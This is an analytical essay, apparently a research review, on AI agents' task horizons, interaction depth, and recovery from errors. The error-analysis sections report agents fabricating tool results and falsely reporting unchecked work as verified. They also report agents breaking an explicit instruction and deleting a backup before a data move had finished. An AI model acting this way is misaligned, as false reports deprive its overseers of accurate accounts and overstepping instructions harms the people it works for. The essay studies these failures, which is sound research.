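In a single turn, an agent can send a whole batch of commands, including a script with loops and branches. Ten independent operations can therefore fit in one turn. Huang and colleagues use two terms from parallel computing to describe what remains. The work of a task is the smallest number of lines, counting both commands and file contents, that would complete it if the agent already knew everything about the computer. Its interaction depth (Huang and colleagues just call it "depth") is the number of turns that must come in sequence because the agent can choose its next commands only after reading the previous output. Formally,

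D* = min over π of [max over e of n(π, e)],

where π is a strategy, e is a possible state of the computer, and n(π, e) is the number of turns the strategy needs in that state. The possible states differ in details that the instructions leave open, such as software versions and file contents. Taking the worst state excludes lucky guesses, and taking the best strategy excludes wasted turns.

Nobody can compute D* for a real task, so Huang and colleagues estimate it. They tell the agent in its instructions that it has at most T turns, stop it after T turns, and grade the final state of the computer. They set T to 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, with up to two runs at each limit. Their estimate of D* is the smallest limit at which either of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, completes the task. They estimate work by counting the lines of the reference solution.

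One of their test tasks involves a lot of work relative to its depth. A file lists ten independent steps, each needing one short command, and both models finished within three turns by writing a script. In a much deeper task, the agent has to build a plugin for virtual private networks on Linux, package it, and move it to a new location. One step is to pack the files into an archive that works elsewhere. An ordinary archive unpacks without error, but the software works in its new location only after the agent finds absolute file paths and makes them relative. The reference solution has 162 lines, and the estimated depth is 40. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 37 turns when it had no turn limit, and neither model succeeded with a limit of 20, so the true number of turns required is probably between 21 and 37.

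### An audit of existing tasks

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 734 tasks from six datasets. AI systems generated the tasks in TMax, FACET, SETA and RST. People wrote the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and reviewed the TerminalWorld-Verified tasks, which come from recordings of real terminal sessions. The table gives medians for the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved without a limit. Its last row describes new tasks that Huang and colleagues built.

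| Dataset | Solved / sampled | Turns without a limit | Interaction depth | Depth of 3 or less | Work (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 94 / 100 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 58 |
| FACET | 53 / 210 | 7 | 2 | 92% | 204 |
| SETA | 91 / 100 | 5 | 1 | 98% | 25 |
| RST | 58 / 200 | 7 | 2 | 79% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 / 39 | 8 | 1 | 89% | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 68 / 85 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
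| New tasks | 54 / 105 | 45 | 40 | 0% | 315 |

Of the 296 AI-generated tasks that the model solved, 278 (94%) have a depth of three or less. Many have a depth of one, so a model can send every command at once without reading any output. The median depth is one for both the AI-generated and the human-made tasks. The generated tasks mainly require more work, with a median solution of 68 lines compared with 17 for the human-made tasks. Only 6% of the generated tasks have a depth of at least five, compared with 10% of the human-made ones.

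The audit leaves out tasks the model could not solve, because a task gets no depth estimate until a model passes it. This excludes about half of the generated tasks, nearly all of them from FACET and RST. If deep tasks are harder, they will be more common among those excluded. Huang and colleagues also left out tasks that need graphics processors or large downloads, which probably removed some with long waits and many rounds of trial and error.

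### Whether depth makes tasks harder

Both human-made datasets come with published results for other models. Across their 105 solved tasks, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after Huang and colleagues controlled for work, with a partial rank correlation of −0.31. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the correlation was −0.49. Squared, these correlations mean that depth accounts for about 10% of the variation in rank that work leaves unexplained across both datasets, and about 24% on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench has only 37 of the solved tasks, so by a rough calculation the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about −0.2 to −0.7. After controlling for depth, the number of turns a model took without a limit had almost no correlation with pass rates (+0.06).

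Bad luck could have produced some of this correlation. When a model rarely succeeds at a task, both runs may fail at a limit that was high enough, which makes a hard task look deeper than it is. Huang and colleagues checked this by keeping only tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both runs without a limit. The correlation for the human-made tasks strengthened to −0.43. The people who wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks also tended to rate the deeper ones as harder, with a partial correlation of +0.55.

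But depth alone did not make a task hard. Huang and colleagues divided the human-made tasks into four groups by depth and work. Tasks high on both had an average pass-rate percentile of 0.29 within their dataset, where lower means harder. The other three groups averaged between 0.53 and 0.59, so tasks high on only one were no harder than tasks low on both. Because the dividing line for depth was two turns, this is weak evidence about tasks that need twenty turns in sequence but little work.

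The amount of work can cause more trouble outside a terminal, where an agent may be unable to put many operations into one script. *Odysseys* (2026) tests agents on long web tasks and reports that they tend to stall partway through tasks that cover many separate items. On a task to plan a birthday weekend in New York, Claude Opus 4.6 spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for every weekend in May and reached the 200-step limit without writing the required summary. The weekends can be checked independently, but each one takes several steps in a browser. Raising the limit from 100 steps to 200 increased the model's score on the hard tasks from 44.5% to 76.5%, so much of the difficulty came from running out of steps.

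In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also define a task's length by what it requires, as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. By this measure, finding and buying headphones under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. They lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps, which they recommend for operating systems and databases, or by combining independent tasks, which they recommend for websites and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, the performance of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet declined slowly at first and then abruptly in all four settings. The abrupt decline came earliest on web tasks. Performance also fell steeply on robot tasks, but held up longer on operating-system and database tasks.

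This suggests that added breadth hurts agents more than added depth, but the two methods used different kinds of task, and controlling a robot may be harder than querying a database. Combining tasks also adds dependencies between them, because a robot that stacks some blocks has to avoid knocking them over while it moves others.

### Tasks built to be deep

Huang and colleagues used an AI agent to build 105 new tasks in real software, nearly all with six parts. For each part, the agent wrote the instructions and then did the work, finding at least one step where the usual method goes wrong. It based the reference solution and automatic checks on what the software had done. It started each later part from the state the previous one had left. Each accepted task cost about $1.08 to generate.

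The parts depend on each other. When Huang and colleagues removed the difficult step from one part of the reference solution, the next part failed in 84% of cases. The agent receives the parts one at a time, so it needs at least one turn for each, but this cannot explain a median depth of 40. To check, they took 25 tasks and merged the parts of each into a single set of instructions. The depth did not fall for 17 of the tasks, although in nine of these the model no longer finished within the original limit.

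Six models attempted the new tasks, with two runs each and a limit of 150 turns.

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% |

GPT-6 Astra, which METR credits with a task horizon of about a working week, was not among them. The top two scores also leave out tasks on which the models' safety filters refused requests (12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 7 for GPT-6.1 Sol). Some of the other failures had little to do with depth. GPT-6 Luna submitted unchecked work within three turns in 18% of runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash broke its own terminal session in 13%. Even so, deeper tasks in the new set had lower pass rates after controlling for work (correlation −0.29, 95% interval −0.53 to −0.02).

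Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on successful parts of 1,272 runs. Its pass rate rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4% to 9.1% on another terminal benchmark, OpenThoughts-TBLite. The runs came from the six models in the table, so Qwen3-8B may have improved because it imitated more capable agents. The experiment did not include a copy trained on those models' runs from shallow tasks, which would have shown whether depth mattered.

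### Do errors compound over six parts?

Huang and colleagues summarise each model's results by its pass rate per part, which is 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.74 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Raised to the sixth power, these rates give about 47% and 16%, the shares of runs that passed all six parts. Huang and colleagues describe this as consistent with small differences in reliability compounding over long tasks, as in the p^n formula.

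The match would occur however the errors arose. For each part, Huang and colleagues divided the number of runs that passed it by the number that reached it. Multiplying these six fractions gives the share of runs that finished, because the intermediate counts cancel. The rate per part is the geometric mean of the six fractions, so raising it to the sixth power must give the same share. If a model failed the first part in 53% of runs and never failed again, its geometric mean would still be 0.88 and its final pass rate 47%, although no errors had compounded.

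Other results from the same tasks are evidence against equal and independent risks. Of the 90 tasks with results from all six models, 29 were not passed by any model. If all tasks were equally hard for a given model and every run were independent, we would expect all twelve runs to fail on fewer than one of the 90 tasks. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty, as METR's do.

A proper test has to measure the parts of a task separately. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting the agent on each part from a correct state, multiplying the pass rates, and comparing the product with the agent's success rate on the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should make all four about 41% of the time. If it makes all four only 10% of the time, something other than the compounding of these separate failure rates is making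 the later repairs harder.

Peng and colleagues found no study that carries out their whole procedure, but ChainSWE, a set of linked software bugs, comes close. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one with correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In *APIFlow-Bench*, by contrast, agents did better on chains than would be expected from their pass rates on the separate parts. Huang and colleagues' tasks would suit such a test because the reference solutions can recreate the correct state before any part of a task.

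### Discoveries and deductions

Interaction depth is the number of rounds of discovery a task requires, while deduction depth is the number of inferences. The question about Orla has a deduction depth of three, but its interaction depth is one because everything needed to answer it is given. Any closed-form problem also has an interaction depth of one, however long its proof.

Huang and colleagues showed the difference with two more test tasks. In one, each of ten steps needed the answer to the previous step, but the agent could read all the instructions in a plain file from the start. Both models finished within three turns. In the other, the instructions for each of six steps were encrypted with the previous answer, and no model finished within three turns. The encrypted task has fewer dependent steps but greater interaction depth, because the agent can't read the next instructions until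 it has the current answer.

Interaction depth includes some turns that aren't discoveries. In the 11 human-made tasks with a depth of at least five, agents also spent turns waiting for slow commands and reading output too long to display at once. A discovery requires an extra turn only when the model couldn't have prepared for what it finds. For example, a script can check which version of a program is present and choose between two commands without adding a turn.

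When turns were limited, the models worked out the computer's likely state in advance instead of checking it. They wrote nearly twice as many tokens when they completed a task of depth one in a single turn as they did without a turn limit. Across all depths, runs at the smallest sufficient turn limit used about as many command lines as unlimited runs. A model that reasons better might therefore need fewer turns for the same task, and so have fewer chances to go wrong. Deductive ability could plausibly lengthen task horizons in this way, but Huang and colleagues did not measure deduction depth.

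### What fills an hour of human work

METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, which combines the time spent on work, discovery and inference. One two-hour task might involve making the same edit to hundreds of files, another finding out why a server won't start, and a third working out a difficult algorithm. Peng and colleagues make the same point by contrasting a hundred independent renames with a database migration that has fewer stages, each building on the last. An agent could finish the renames with one script, so its time horizon on such tasks could grow by hours without the agent reasoning more deeply or handling more surprises.

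New models get better at merging actions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash always finished the simple ten-step tasks within three turns, while its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did about one step per turn and never finished that quickly. Using fewer turns per hour of human work is one way models' task horizons could outgrow their reliable depth.

The distinction might also explain the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's data, if the longer tasks in that range mostly add typing and reading rather than discoveries or inferences. For this explanation to hold, tasks above 30 minutes would have to become deeper as well as larger. METR's typical long task, in which each repair to a complex system exposes new faults, seems to fit. But Huang and colleagues did not audit METR's tasks, and their results for terminal datasets may not apply to them.

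Running METR's tasks under turn limits would test this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian use a statistical model that splits each task's difficulty for AI into a part that human time predicts, a part shared with similar tasks, and a remainder. If interaction depth matters, it should help predict the second and third parts. Separating discovery from inference would take another experiment, in which the agent gets a full description of the computer before it starts. The description should help agents a lot on tasks that are hard because of the discovery involved, but only a little where the difficulty is in the inference.

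## Recovery from errors: what records of agent runs show

An agent working in a terminal often gets a sign of a mistake within seconds, because a command or test fails. This feedback could let it finish tasks with many more dependent steps than it can chain together without it.

### Adding repair to the compounding model

Suppose a model makes an error on each step with probability e, and notices and repairs each error with probability r. Only unrepaired errors ruin the task, so the effective error rate is e(1 − r). The longest chain with a 50% chance of success is then

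n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e(1 − r)),

or roughly 0.69 / (e(1 − r)). The table gives this length for an error rate of 1%.

| Errors repaired (r) | Effective error rate | 50% length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

The share of errors an agent fails to repair, 1 − r, affects the length of task it can complete exactly as much as its error rate does. Repairing 95% of errors instead of 90% halves that share and doubles the length.

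METR's 50% horizon grew about 91-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Better error repair could in principle explain all of this growth, but only at a very high success rate. If GPT-4 repaired none of its errors, Claude Opus 4.5 would have to repair 98.9% of its own to account for the growth without making errors less often. If GPT-4 already repaired half, Claude Opus 4.5 would have to repair 99.5%.

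Models also repair some errors in closed-form problems. A reasoning model can catch a mistake in its own chain of thought, and a test of reliable depth counts only the errors that remain. Task horizon differs from depth because it also reflects the extra repair that outside feedback makes possible. If feedback removed the same share of the remaining errors in every generation of models, depth and horizon would still double at the same pace. The horizon grows faster than depth only if that share increases.

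A constant r also does not change the shape of the success curve. The effective error rate is still the same at every step, so the 50% length is still 3.1 times the 80% length. Agents would produce the falling hazard rates that Hamilton fitted to METR's data only if they got better at repairing errors as a task went on.

### Errors that repair cannot reach

Repairing a mistake also takes steps, and any of them can go wrong. If 1% of steps fail and the agent repairs 90% of its errors, repairs of 20 steps each raise the total number of steps by about 22%. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time then falls from 693 required steps to about 570. If a repair takes more than about 111 steps, each repair leads on average to at least one more, and the agent makes no net progress.

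An agent may also damage correct work by trying to repair it, as one terminal agent did when it broke a working script while trying to fix a minor flaw. One such mistake per 1,000 steps would cut the 693 steps to about 346.

Some errors give no sign that anything is wrong. If 5% of errors are silent, r cannot exceed 95%, and the 50% length cannot exceed about 1,400 steps, however good the agent is at debugging. Tests can miss such errors. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, in which nearly 30% of the fixes that passed the tests behaved differently from the fix a person had written. Not all of these differences are mistakes, but the tests did not reveal any that were.

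Other errors are obvious and permanent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang et al.) gives the example of an agent that deletes a backup before it has finished moving a database. In another example, an email agent was instructed never to answer messages from outside the organisation, but it answered a polite one after hundreds of turns of routine correspondence. That error was silent because the mail program did not flag it, and permanent because the agent could not unsend the message.

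Restoring an earlier copy of the agent does not solve this. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary programs attach a key to each request so that the receiver can discard duplicates. But an agent's model writes the request again, and the new version may differ from the original, so a key derived from the original may no longer match.

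### Where corrections come from

In a closed-form problem, a model can check its work only by rereading its own text. Chen and colleagues conclude from the literature that such self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning. In the laboratory tests, too, rechecking running sums helped models little, and models often missed errors in their own proofs that they could spot in isolation.

Other models can help as reviewers, but perhaps not much. Chen and colleagues describe Tiered Agentic Oversight, a system for healthcare that arranges AI agents in tiers, like nurses, physicians and specialists. Its lower tiers caught as many as 24% of individual agents' errors. If r is 24%, the formula gives a chain only about a third longer.

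A computer is a more independent check because its output does not depend on what the agent believes. An error message may show which line is faulty. The agent can also settle a doubt by running a command, such as one that shows which version of a program is installed.

The gain can be large even when the feedback is only "right" or "wrong". Without feedback, an agent with 99% step accuracy would complete a task of 200 dependent steps 13% of the time. If a reliable test followed every 20 steps and the agent could attempt each stretch up to three times, it would complete each stretch 99.4% of the time and the whole task 94% of the time. This improvement would take about 22% more steps and no increase in the agent's deductive ability.

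Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied a more extreme version, in which a searcher has to produce one exact sequence of L actions. Any wrong action ends the attempt, and nothing indicates how far the searcher got. With A possible actions at each step, a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/A^L, so the expected number of attempts is A^L. In a second condition, landmarks divided the sequence into segments that the searcher could solve separately, and the number of attempts depended mainly on the length of the longest segment instead of the whole sequence.

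With four possible actions and 12 steps, for example, random search needs about 16.8 million attempts on average. Two landmarks that split the sequence into three equal segments reduce this to 256 attempts per segment, or 768 in all. If the searcher misses one landmark, two segments merge into one of eight steps, and the total rises to about 65,800. Liao also varied the chance of missing a landmark and found that the difficulty quickly rose back towards its original level as segments merged.

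The experiment counts attempts until the first success, which is different from a language model's accuracy in one attempt. It shows how landmarks change the number of attempts a random searcher needs, but a real agent is already far better than a random searcher.

Liao's theoretical argument is closer to the p^n formula. It defines a model's "decision advantage" as the probability of the right conclusion minus that of the wrong one, given the model's internal state. If this advantage shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, it falls below any chosen threshold τ after at most

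L* = (1/γ) · ln(ρ₀/τ)

steps, where ρ₀ is the advantage at the start and γ is the rate of decline. With ρ₀ = 1, τ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, L* is again 69 steps. Liao assumes the constant shrinkage instead of deriving it, and also assumes that the model never backtracks and gets no outside signal that could remove its uncertainty. Feedback breaks the last assumption, so the limit does not carry over to agents that receive it.

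### Seven ways for a run to fail

Records of agent runs can show whether agents use their feedback well. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on over 700 tasks, in which agents used websites, operating systems and databases or controlled simulated robots. They sorted the failures into seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The system refuses a command, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
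| Instruction | A robot told to use a bowl of a different colour uses the matching one |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before moving the data |
| History error accumulation* | The agent keeps clicking an element that does not respond |
| False assumption | The agent writes queries for a column that it assumes every table has |
| Catastrophic forgetting* | The agent starts shopping for new goods only, then picks a refurbished one |
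| Memory limitation* | The agent loses figures that have dropped out of its context window |

The asterisks mark the categories that Wang and colleagues consider rare in short tasks. The first four categories, "process-level" failures that arise as the run unfolds, made up 72.5% of the total. The other three, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's design, made up 27.5%. A run can belong to several categories.

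In two of the examples, the refused command and the dead button, the agent had the feedback it needed but did not use it. Frequent error messages therefore do not guarantee a high r.

None of the seven categories neatly matches a chain of deduction that grew too long. Planning errors come closest, because ordering the parts of a task requires inference. But the agent that deleted the backup could have avoided that error just by recognizing that the move might fail, which does not require a deep argument.

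As tasks got longer, failures of planning and memory became more common relative to other failures, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix them. The models they studied date from 2025, and the best agents' measured horizons have since grown from a few hours to about a working week. But developers also changed the training and the surrounding software, so this growth does not refute the conclusion.

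A language model assigned the category labels. Wang and colleagues checked agreement on 40 failed runs using κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts agreed with each other at κ = 0.61, and the model agreed with one human annotator at κ = 0.84. People therefore disagree about a fair number of cases, and the model's labels may partly reflect one person's reading of them. The shares cover only failed runs, so they cannot be used to calculate r, which would also require counting the mistakes that agents fixed in successful runs.

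### Early errors and ignored evidence

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces individual errors through 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents share a task. Eighty-eight runs come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer questions with the web and other tools. Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest error whose effects carried through to the final failure.

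Of the failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made despite adequate information. Another 26% began with a fabrication, such as reporting a search that never took place, and 11% began with a misread or dropped observation. Most of the rest began with poor coordination between agents, faulty tools or a defective task description. Some of the wrong decisions could have come from long deductions, but the categories do not separate these from simple misjudgments.

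In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. This is more direct evidence of when errors occur than pass-or-fail results can provide. If the risk of error were constant during a run, and second independent errors were about as common as the annotator recorded (34 of 95), the median would be at roughly 40%. The earlier median fits a risk that falls as a run proceeds.

This pattern could also arise in other ways. An agent that does not notice an error may continue for a long time, which makes the error look earlier relative to the whole run. Most runs begin with planning, so planning errors tend to come early. Failed runs alone also cannot give a hazard rate, because they leave out the agents that got through the same stages safely. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a larger study that the paper cites, found a similar pattern in 1,794 runs by coding agents. The first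 error usually occurred early, and its symptoms appeared much later.

Errors take more work to repair when their effects appear late. In the Who&When runs, the median gap between an error and its visible result was 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 and the longest was 126. By the time the result was visible, other agents had often built on the mistake.

The agents could have caught many of these errors sooner. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 41 of those runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent responsible for checking an answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

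An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response to the error in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so they returned to the same loop.

The complete lack of successful repairs is weak evidence about r, because it follows almost automatically from how the study chose its errors. If agents had fully repaired an error in time, its consequences would not have reached the final failure, and the annotator would have recorded a different error or none. Some repairs are visible indirectly in the Who&When runs. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in each of these runs, and in 11 of them that mistake came before the error Claude recorded. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the earlier mistake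 and then failed because of another.

The paper also estimates which safeguards might have helped. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the error. An independent judge that read the ignored evidence could have caught 74% of the errors. These estimates are Claude's judgments about the records, since nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place.

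Some failures had little to do with any agent's reasoning. A scan of 58 Who&When runs by one system, Magentic-One, found that a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Such failures lower a measured success rate just as wrong deductions do.

The study has other limits. The researchers report checking Claude's annotations by hand only for the 11 runs in which Claude marked the error at a later step than the human annotator did. The error locations marked by Claude and by humans were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 Who&When runs. Both collections date from 2025 and so predate the longest task horizons. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about actions that cannot be undone.

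### Runs that derail

An average repair rate can obscure the difference between two kinds of error. Suppose 90% of errors are slips, such as a mistyped command, and the agent repairs 99% of them. The other 10% are false beliefs, of which it repairs only 20%. With a 1% error rate per step, the 50% length is about 780 steps. Repairing every slip would raise it only to about 870, while repairing 60% of the false beliefs would raise it to about 1,400. Further progress would then depend mostly on repairing errors that the agent does not recognise as errors.

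Long runs offer some support for this picture. A run of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, can exceed 20 million tokens, but the individual decisions are simple. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the runs that broke down involved misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders or repeated loops. A person would recover from a misread schedule in minutes, but the agents sometimes based everything they did afterward on such a mistake.

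Chen and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what sets off such breakdowns. They also cite *TRAJEVAL*, a diagnostic study of coding agents that fail after they have found the right part of the code. Failures would be unlikely to cluster at one stage if every step carried the same risk.

These cases show that r can drop almost to zero once an agent has lost its way. Kwa and colleagues attributed part of the growth in task horizons to better adaptation to mistakes, but run records from a single period cannot show how much, because they cannot separate its effect from those of the other causes.

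### Changing only the feedback

A cleaner test would change only the feedback and keep the model and task the same. On generated proofs, for example, the model could be told after each step whether the step was valid in one group of runs, and told nothing in another. If the simple model holds, the 50% length with feedback divided by the length without it equals 1/(1 − r), where r now covers only the extra repair that feedback allows. A tenfold difference would mean that feedback led to the repair of 90% of the errors that would otherwise have survived. Repeating the test on successive models would show whether r has been rising.

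The Project Euler results allow a rough estimate of r. With software that could report whether an answer was right, GPT-5's horizon was 2.6 times as long as without it, and Grok 4 Fast's was 5.4 times as long. If feedback were the only difference and the number of steps were proportional to human time, r would be about 62% for GPT-5 and 81% for Grok 4 Fast. But the software also let the models split problems into parts and submit several answers, so these values are probably too high.

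The effect of removing feedback from a software task is harder to interpret, because an agent that cannot see the output of its commands loses both the chance to correct mistakes and facts it needs to choose the next command. To remove only the chance to correct mistakes, the experimenter would have to supply those facts at the start. This is difficult in a task with a large interaction depth, because much of what the agent needs to know depends on what it does.

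### Tasks without a quick check

Some work provides little feedback, and Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

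Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

METR (2026) used both kinds of task when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a trial run shows whether a change helped. Another used a set of conceptual arguments rated by people. A model judging such an argument has the whole text and nothing to run, much as in a closed-form problem.

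Agents may do poorly on judgment tasks because they lack chances to recover from errors, or because of their training, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as work where success is slow to confirm. Under either explanation, agents should do better at coding than at judgment. Giving an agent quick expert comments on its drafts could distinguish the two. If missing feedback is the problem, the agent should improve a great deal within the same task. If the model never learned what makes a good evaluation, comments on one draft should help less with the next new design.

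Reliable depth might predict performance better on judgment tasks than on software tasks, but this is a conjecture. On software tasks, two models with the same depth can have very different horizons if one repairs its errors more often. That advantage shrinks when neither model gets useful feedback, and how far each can reason without a mistake should then matter more.

One good reason to doubt the conjecture is that judging a philosophical argument may depend less on following many steps than on deciding whether a premise is plausible, and training on logic puzzles may do little to improve that skill. Scoring the same models on both kinds of task would test the conjecture. If it is right, reliable depth should correlate more strongly with the judgment scores than with the software horizons, after controlling for general capability.
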